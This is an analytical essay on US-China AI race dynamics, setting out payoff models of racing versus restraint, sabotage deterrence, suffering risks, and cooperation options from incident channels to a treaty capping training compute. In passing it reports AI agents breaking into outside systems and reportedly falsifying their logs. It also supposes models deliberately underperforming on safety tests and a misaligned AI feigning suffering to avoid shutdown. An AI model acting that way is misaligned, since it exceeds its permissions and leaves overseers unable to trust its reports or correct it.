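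On these premises, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear strike, betting that the United States would not respond with all-out war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this danger. China might not grasp what is at stake, but that contradicts the second premise. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time to be careful. Good security would not solve the problem either. It would stop Chinese spies from stealing the technology and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

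A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could overpower every foreign army could overpower its maker's army too, and the rapid improvement that makes the state's advantage over its rivals decisive would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This would make a coup much easier, so an America that raced to protect liberal democracy might lose its own democracy as a result of winning.

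In an illustration by Katzke and Futerman, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so even poor ways of checking on a rival could support an agreement. But Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, and the threshold is so low because 10 is much larger than 2.

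Katzke and Futerman's argument is most effective against people who firmly hold both premises. A government that expected AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage would have less reason to fear a Chinese attack or its own system, and might still want to stay ahead. They accept this, and distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence.

### How costly a catastrophe has to be

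Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interested states prefer a moratorium. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. The 15 per cent figure is based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pause is temporary in this model, since one state eventually builds superintelligence safely.

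A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state C, which can be greater than 1. A further quantity, σ, measures uncertainty about the technology, which makes the outcome depend less on capability. For two equally capable states, mutual restraint is stable if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/2 − 1

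and pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/2 − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, and the two thresholds are roughly 1.6 and 8.9. If the loss from a catastrophe is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty makes restraint easier. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W drops to 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2.

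The states' interests diverge when one is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe costs more than about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because speed gives it its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two costs "Subversion". An American lead could therefore make the United States willing to pause and China unwilling.

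Governments act on the harm they perceive, so they may keep competing even though a threshold of 1.6 seems low for an event that might kill everyone. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates but argue that this is changing. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government institutes for AI safety that followed. This evidence shows concern, but not a willingness to give up a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump was still insisting in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins.

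The model also leaves out domestic politics, further rounds of the race, and the option of continuing more carefully. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar pattern by a different route in their model of pacing between firms. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the top speed of development. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, two cutoffs decide what happens:

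- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not

The cutoffs differ because a firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each avoids some of the damage that its rival's progress would have done.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 0.6, or about a 45 per cent chance of disaster per unit of time, either racing or restraint is possible. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer stable at the same hazard rate. Safety research favours restraint in this model, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that it can encourage states to deploy dangerous systems.

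Agreements may also come too late. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, even firms following the pacing strategy keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. The same should hold for a government that cared about its citizens' lives.

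### The case for winning the race

A supporter of racing can accept all this and still distrust an agreement. In both versions of the payoff example, the state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result apart from disaster. The United States would be relying on China, whose government controls the country's press, companies and data centres, and compliance may be difficult to check. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

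Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, resulting in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that considers losing control and Chinese domination equally bad will build the system, because it faces a 10 per cent risk by building and a 20 per cent risk by holding back. But if a Chinese project also carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the overall chance of losing control would be only 2 per cent if the United States held back. Building is therefore safer for the country but five times as dangerous for humanity, and a government elected to protect the country might choose it in good conscience.

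A lead might also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays have reportedly been influential in Washington, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment. This fits the 2013 race model, where a larger lead allows more precautions. Supporters add that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems, and perhaps use them to help with the research, so slowing down AI would slow down safety work too. Washington could then use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime on favorable terms.

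The winner's values may matter even more, because the first state to control superintelligence might be able to shape the world permanently. An authoritarian winner could abolish free elections everywhere and watch every citizen. A liberal democracy, with its courts, free press and opposition, might leave other societies to live as they choose.

MacAskill and Trammell's model, in which the value of the future is Surviving times Flourishing, can show how strong this consideration might be. Suppose Flourishing is 12 per cent after a liberal victory and 4 per cent after an authoritarian one. Without an all-out American effort, each is equally likely and the chance of survival is 90 per cent, so the future is worth 7.2 per cent of the best one we could realistically hope for. Suppose such an effort cuts the chance of survival to 80 per cent but raises the chance of a liberal victory from 50 to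 80 per cent. The future is then worth 8.3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but someone who believes similar ones can favour racing out of concern for humanity as a whole.

### Doubts about what winning would bring

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, arguing that it is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that the winner may not dominate the loser.

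These two changes are not enough to justify restraint. Racing is now as good as holding back against a restrained rival, and still better against one that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on this last step. Their conclusion therefore requires cooperation to bring benefits beyond the absence of a race, such as joint safety research and less danger of war.

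A state that used its lead in AI to work on alignment would address only one of several dangers. A technical solution would not stop a malevolent group from seizing an obedient system, dissuade a frightened rival from starting a war, or keep people from gradually handing over power to machines because their competitors do. Those problems need laws, institutions and negotiations, which take time and are harder to develop under secrecy. A racing state would also get little use from tests for dangerous abilities, because stopping when an AI failed them would put its lead at risk.

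The United States may not keep its lead, because a rival could copy the leading system. Researchers rate the security of AI developers on a five-level scale, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Only level five would keep out a major state's best hackers. An advantage might be decisive only if the winner were many steps ahead, which theft or sabotage could prevent.

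Rendall and colleagues question whether the winner would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, then persuade, intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also requires a government that wants to use the lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. Another administration might behave differently, but nobody can know which will be in office when the choice arises.

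The argument about values is also weaker if victory might empower an American dictator, as Katzke and Futerman fear, because the futures after an American and a Chinese victory would then differ less. If Flourishing in the calculation above is 9 per cent after an American victory and 7 per cent after a Chinese one, racing gives 6.9 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent without racing. The lower chance of survival then outweighs the better odds of an American victory.

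The United States also may not have a rival to beat. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China is not racing, an American race could give it a reason to start. However, public behaviour is weak evidence of what a state might do in secret, and China could change course later.

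It is harder to say what the United States should do if it knows that China will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer this question because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Their view is reasonable for 2026, but supporters of racing would still have an argument if clear evidence of a Chinese project appeared.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about the danger of war. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. The same complacency makes them more likely to lose control of AI. They might take greater risks if a rival's intelligence explosion were clearly under way, as the United States did when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. A race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous,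 especially the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

Dung co-authored all three papers (*Against racing to AGI*, the triple-risk paper and the moratorium model), so they are not three separate judgments against racing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

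States that do not trust each other might still hold back from building superintelligence if each could wreck the other's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each government would know this, so neither would start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and that careful management could prevent escalation.

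The payoff example shows how this could work. In one version, racing alone carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and yields 0.8. Suppose a rival's sabotage succeeds half the time and returns both states to mutual restraint, but the damage leaves the racing state with 0.5 instead of 0.7. Racing is then worth 0.65 on average, less than the 0.7 from holding back. The threat of sabotage removes the incentive to race without requiring either state to trust the other's intentions.

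The fear of defeat that makes the threat of sabotage credible also makes a government willing to risk war. With the same numbers, a state whose rival races anyway can expect 0.43 from sabotage and 0.3 from joining the race. It would still prefer sabotage even if sabotage had a 30 per cent chance of starting a war, counting war as 0 like any other disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the threat least dangerous while covert sabotage works. But even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few highly damaging cyberattacks, and AI may help developers repair weaknesses faster than attackers can find them. If covert sabotage stops working, only missiles are left, and a government might bomb a data centre that it wrongly believes houses a secret project. Deterrence also fails if an important decision-maker does not know about the threat or does not believe it. It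 may also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the large data centres that make good targets.

It is unclear whether deterrence is riskier than a race. Deterrence could buy time for safety research and negotiations, but it could also encourage states to build strongly power-seeking AI systems for use against each other, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about s-risks. Deterrence would also accustom governments, and perhaps their AI systems, to making threats, whereas a treaty that eased hostility would reduce the occasions for them.

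### When some disasters are worse than extinction

Like the 2013 race model, the payoff example scores every disaster as 0, so a quick extinction counts the same as a future in which misaligned AI fills space with suffering minds. If some disasters would lead to that kind of future, the average disaster is worth less than 0.

Suppose an accident leads to a future worth −1. In the version with a 20 per cent risk, racing alone now yields 0.6, less than the 0.7 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing too yields −0.2, while holding back yields −0.04. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Including futures this bad greatly strengthens the case for cooperation, as long as they result from accidents.

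Fear of an outcome worse than extinction makes a state less willing to hold back if a rival's victory could bring that outcome about, for example by leading to a cruel tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Suppose losing is worth −1 and a disaster is again worth 0. In the version with a 40 per cent risk, a state now needs to be 86 per cent sure of its rival before it holds back, instead of 64 per cent. If losing and disaster are both worth −1, the figure is 50 per cent. Fear of a rival's victory and fear of disaster therefore have opposite effects on cooperation, and the outcome depends on which is greater.

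In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat but never less bad. Katzke and Futerman's example treats the two as equally bad. If it let them differ, and a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the United States should hold back once it considered human extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination.

People have disagreed about this comparison before. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite judgement. Compton's view is easier to defend if tyranny eventually ends, as every past tyranny has. If AI could make tyranny permanent and spread it through space, many people with downside-focused views would reject his choice.

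Governments may not distinguish between disasters by how much suffering follows them. A state that cared only about its own citizens would consider every disaster that killed them equally bad, however many artificial minds suffered afterwards. That suffering would not change its choice between racing and holding back, even where it made restraint far more important for the world as a whole.

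## Forms of cooperation and their effects on each risk

Governments that prefer restraint still have to decide how to cooperate. They could begin by warning each other about accidents, which takes little effort and does not require them to agree about superintelligence. At the other extreme, they could build advanced AI together and share the profits. Each measure interrupts a different step toward disaster, and most could do harm if governments design them badly.

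### Incident channels

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that an AI system has done something dangerous. The United States and China agreed in 2023 to work towards one, but their first talks, in Switzerland the following year, went badly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegates dismissed the subject as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap whenever Washington proposes limits on a capability.

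In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed the US and Chinese governments. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel and hold a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides would meet by November.

Both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, as the consultant Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Triolo suggested cases where an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

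Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing might think it was an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack. A channel would do much less to prevent an AI takeover, although regular reports would at least show both governments how often developers lose control of their systems.

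A government that had ordered an attack could misuse the channel by claiming the attack was an accident. Its rival would want proof, such as the AI system's logs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tried to falsify theirs. A government caught lying this way might not be believed when it later gave an honest warning.

People who worry about s-risk gain something from fewer wars, though a channel can leave the two governments as hostile as before.

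### Shared safety research

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for AI research that the United States and China could share safely. Academics in the two countries already work together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

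Bucknall and colleagues warn that shared research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built tool. They consider the least risky work to be verification, such as methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and writing common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. Joint testing is harder, especially for dangers such as biological weapons, where the tests may reveal secrets. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

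Safety research addresses the problem of a developer that wants to be careful but does not know how. Bostrom thought that rivalry worsens this problem by keeping safety insights secret, but Tomasik replied in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that secrecy also slows everyone down.

An example shows when each is right. Suppose two rivals each make ten discoveries a year about how to make AI more powerful and six about how to control it, with no overlap. AI becomes dangerous after 100 discoveries about making it more powerful, and controlling it takes 80 discoveries about control.

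| What the rivals share | Years until AI is dangerous | Control discoveries by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 60 |
| Everything | 5 | 60 |
| Control discoveries only | 10 | 120 |
| Control discoveries and half of the rest | 6.7 | 80 |

If the rivals share everything, they learn about control faster, but the danger also arrives five years sooner, so they understand control no better when it comes. They also have less time for laws and treaties. If they share only what they know about control, they are well prepared, and they can tolerate leaks of up to half of their discoveries about power.

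Some leakage is hard to avoid. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. But two rivals pursuing the same commercial breakthroughs probably duplicate much of each other's work on making AI more powerful, so sharing that work would speed them up less than in the example above. Tomasik's objection is therefore strong against complete openness but weaker against sharing selected safety research.

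In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology can lead states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. Safety research could also turn a complete failure into a near miss, which might cause more suffering. On downside-focused views, a joint research programme would be much more valuable if it also studied near misses and how AI systems bargain.

### Common tests and prohibited uses

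Governments could also agree on how to test AI systems and on what to do when a system fails. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods would still leave each country free to ignore the results.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a plan under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It said that common standards would let a company be cautious without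 falling behind, and cited how its own pause in September had set it back.

Dario Amodei published a proposal for American legislation on the same day, 30 November. It includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. With a 90-day wait, a company could develop at most about four generations of models a year. If China adopted the same rule, the rule would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion in both countries.

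Tests stop a dangerous system only if they detect the danger. A model might deliberately do badly on them, and developers might train models to pass. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can fail to reflect capabilities gained in later training. Governments also tend to promote standards that suit their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese firms that pushed telecommunications standards through an international body, after which China could impose them on foreign companies. They add that such misuse is the exception.

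The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on prohibiting certain uses of AI. In November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit mentions this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

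A rule of this kind makes machines less likely to start or escalate a war by themselves. It also interrupts one route to s-risk, in which an AI carries out a military threat that no human would have chosen to, but it does not protect against a human who wants to be cruel.

### Limits on computing power and a halt

The most ambitious safety proposals would halt the development of more powerful AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let humanity stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Countries could build it even if they disagreed about whether they would ever need it. MIRI wants them to use it, and thinks the halt might have to last for decades.

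MIRI's *Summary* of this work, updated in 2026, describes how a halt would work. Governments would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, restrict the publication of methods that reduce the need for chips, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. Narrow AI systems, such as those in medicine, could continue.

The team compares this plan with three alternatives:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
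|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who already favoured a halt, with no model or data to support them. The medium rating for lock-in is still informative because it shows that even the plan's supporters think it could lead to lock-in. MIRI considers this risk relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and higher if one country imposes a halt after winning a decisive lead.

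More than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of halt in October 2026. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, so that people could keep using today's AI. The plan relies on a few companies dominating much of the chip supply chain.

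Amodei rejects any full halt as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that safe development is possible. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more sympathetic in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks a wiser civilisation would show considerable restraint as AI approached dangerous levels, and that ours should at least build the capacity to do so. His doubts are mostly about whether states could restrain AI in practice without causing other harm.

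### What a slowdown gains and loses

A slowdown helps if researchers use the time to make AI safer. But in the meantime, other developers may catch up, and the means to build dangerous AI may accumulate unused. AI policy researchers call this second problem an overhang.

A company or country can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts. An agreement removes this limit among its signatories, but not between them and outsiders. If the best outsider is three years behind and works at full speed, it reaches the frontier after three years, and the signatories must then stop it, let it pass or start racing again. The 2013 race model predicts more risk-taking when rivals are nearly level, so the new race could be worse than the one they interrupted.

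Overhangs grow with time. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model, and a dollar buys one and a half times as much computing power as the year before. The cost of training that model then falls by two thirds every year. After five years, a model that once cost a billion dollars to train would cost about four million. Many more groups could afford it, and any large developer that broke the agreement could make an enormous leap in capability at once.

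A ban on new training chips would remove only part of this overhang. With these numbers, better algorithms alone would still produce a 32-fold gain. Carlsmith regards research on algorithms as much harder to monitor or prevent than access to chips, so any computing power that remains outside the limits becomes more dangerous every year. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage might slow them, but nobody knows by how much.

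Carlsmith prefers a slowdown that keeps applying at each new level of capability, with conditions that developers can meet before they move to the next, to a single pause after which the race resumes. This would release an overhang gradually. But somebody has to decide whether developers have met the conditions, and he suspects that inspectors from several countries could not do this without seeing one another's algorithms. A slowdown designed this way may therefore spread the knowledge that its members wanted to guard.

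The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends moving slowly through critical windows, the ranges of capability in which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, similarly argues for an extra year when AI starts to speed up its own development. He writes that it would be even better to stretch an intelligence explosion over ten years instead of the 3 to 12 months it might otherwise take. A short, well-timed slowdown also leaves less time for an overhang to build up, though governments could easily mistime it.

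If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. In a simplified version, 1 per cent of them die each year of other causes, and everyone who lives to see safe superintelligence gains a vastly longer life. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that these people should generally accept a delay of a few years at most. For anyone who also counts future generations, the deaths matter just as much but are very small compared with the value at stake, so much longer delays can be justified.

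On a downside-focused view, there is little hurry to settle space, and a delay leaves time to find out whether software can suffer. The main worry is who would enforce the limits. The blogger thedavidsj points out in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that anyone in charge of the world's computing power would necessarily hold great power. A cruel government that captured that position could block every rival while building whatever it liked.

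### A joint international project

States could go beyond limits on AI and pool their researchers, chips and money in one project. Tomasik thought global unification might be the best hope, because a single world government with a monopoly on military development would have nobody to race against. A joint AI project would create a similar monopoly for one technology, which would remove the reason to rush, at least among its members. It would also avoid the danger of two hostile AI systems threatening each other, which is one of the main routes to an agential s-risk.

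Big joint projects are often slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment whose partners include the United States, China and Russia. It is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. For a dangerous technology, slowness might be welcome, but only if nobody outside the project can go faster. A joint project would therefore need limits on outside development, which have the drawbacks described above.

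Todd opposes having a single leading project because it could gain too much power and there would be no backup if it went wrong. A mistake in its design would affect everyone. If an error gave one of several AI systems slightly wrong values, the other systems might contain it, whereas a lone system could spread the error through space. How bad the outcome could be depends heavily on who governs the project and whose values it serves.

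### Sharing the benefits

Todd warns that countries may start a war if they expect AI to leave them permanently behind. He suggests a "grand bargain", a treaty under which the leading countries share the benefits of AI and the others agree not to rush ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also mentions benefit sharing as a possible way for states to move from threatening each other's projects to a verified agreement.

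The earlier two-state example shows how a bargain could change incentives. When racing alone carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it is worth 0.8 and mutual restraint is worth 0.7, so both states race. If the winner, whose prize is worth 1, must give the loser benefits worth 0.15, racing alone is worth only 0.68, and a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. A transfer of 0.2, a fifth of the prize, is enough to end the race in this example, because holding back is then better even against a rival that races (0.32 instead of 0.30).

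Promising a rival a share of the profits works only if money can compensate for defeat. A government that fears conquest will not feel much safer with such a promise, particularly when the winner could stop paying. Sharing the technology would be more reassuring, but would also help the recipient build dangerous systems. Chan considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Benefit sharing spreads power more widely than a joint project does, and it should make conflict less likely by easing resentment. It could still increase incidental s-risks. If the wealth came from artificial workers that suffered, every government that received a share would have a reason not to investigate their suffering.

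### Provisions against astronomical suffering

None of these forms deals directly with suffering. MIRI's four risks include it only where it follows from lock-in or war. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times listed the main concerns as hacking, biological weapons, runaway agents, military use and mass surveillance. Todd includes digital minds and s-risks among his priorities, but estimates that only tens of people worldwide work on these and related questions, such as how to govern space settlement.

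An agreement could limit how AI systems make threats. States might promise to test how their systems bargain, to require human approval before a system carries out any threat, and not to deploy systems that can irrevocably commit themselves to causing harm. Baumann has proposed enforced rules against threats and surrogate goals. Nuclear powers are unlikely to give up threats altogether, since deterrence depends on them. They might accept a narrower rule against threatening to create suffering minds, because no army needs such threats for its defence.

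Protections for possibly sentient AI would matter most where treating it well slows development, so a state that adopted them would have reason to want its rival held to the same standard. Thomas Metzinger goes further and calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. If the law instead protected AI systems from deletion or confinement, developers might hesitate to shut down a dangerous one, and a misaligned AI could exploit this by pretending to suffer. A moratorium avoids this problem, but welfare rules should allow for an emergency shutdown.

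States could also forbid the deliberate creation of suffering minds, whether for punishment, revenge or amusement. Baumann's proposed ban on deliberate harm would cover this. Todd's suggestion that the most powerful models should not obey any single person would also help, although he intends it to prevent a seizure of power. A ban would be hard to enforce because anyone with enough computing power could run such minds in secret. A state able to inspect every computer for them could also spy on all its citizens. Checks on large data centres would be less intrusive and would cover the places where suffering on a huge scale is possible.

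Governments would give up little by accepting these provisions today, because no one knows of an AI that suffers or has threatened to make others suffer. For the same reason, governments could easily ignore them. The provisions would fit best with common tests and prohibited uses, on which the United States and China have already reached some agreement.

### The forms compared

In the table below, "argued" means the claim rests on reasoning alone, and "modelled" means a formal model supports it under the model's assumptions. "Observed", which applies to only one entry, means someone has measured at least part of the effect.

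| Form | Extinction risk | S-risk | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Lower, through fewer accidental wars (argued) | Slightly lower, though hostility may remain (argued) | Little change (argued) |
| Shared safety research | Lower if little else leaks (argued); higher if it encourages deployment (modelled) | Lower if it covers near misses and bargaining (argued) | Slightly lower if a rival catches up (argued) |
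| Common tests and prohibited uses | Lower if the tests detect danger (argued) | Lower where humans keep control of force (argued) | Slightly higher if leading states write the rules to suit themselves (argued) |
| Limits on computing power or a halt | Lower while rivals keep pace with safety research (modelled); higher if an overhang is released suddenly (argued) | Lower if the time is well used; higher if a cruel government controls enforcement (argued) | Higher (argued) |
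| Joint project | Usually lower, because fewer teams compete (modelled) | Lower from conflict; higher if the single system has bad values (argued) | Much higher (argued) |
| Benefit sharing | Lower if the promise is credible (modelled) | Lower from conflict; higher if the income depends on suffering (argued) | Lower (argued) |
| Rules on threats, sentient AI and cruelty | Little change, or higher if they hinder shutdown (argued) | Lower (argued); language models can follow surrogate goals in simple tests (observed) | Higher if enforcement requires mass surveillance (argued) |

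## Whether agreements on AI can be reached, verified and kept

A halt to frontier AI would require more of governments than any lesser form of cooperation, because each would have to give up something it values and let a rival check that it had done so. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty for such a halt, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work and where it might fail. Many less ambitious agreements would need some of the same checks.

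### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every country by offering security and access to permitted AI, and put economic pressure on states that refused.

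The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone may carry out smaller runs.

This limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system.

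Developers could still make progress within the limit by finding better algorithms, so the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

Before ending the halt, governments might require several years of success by researchers in solving alignment problems, and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a worldwide moratorium in treaty form before MIRI drafted its treaty.

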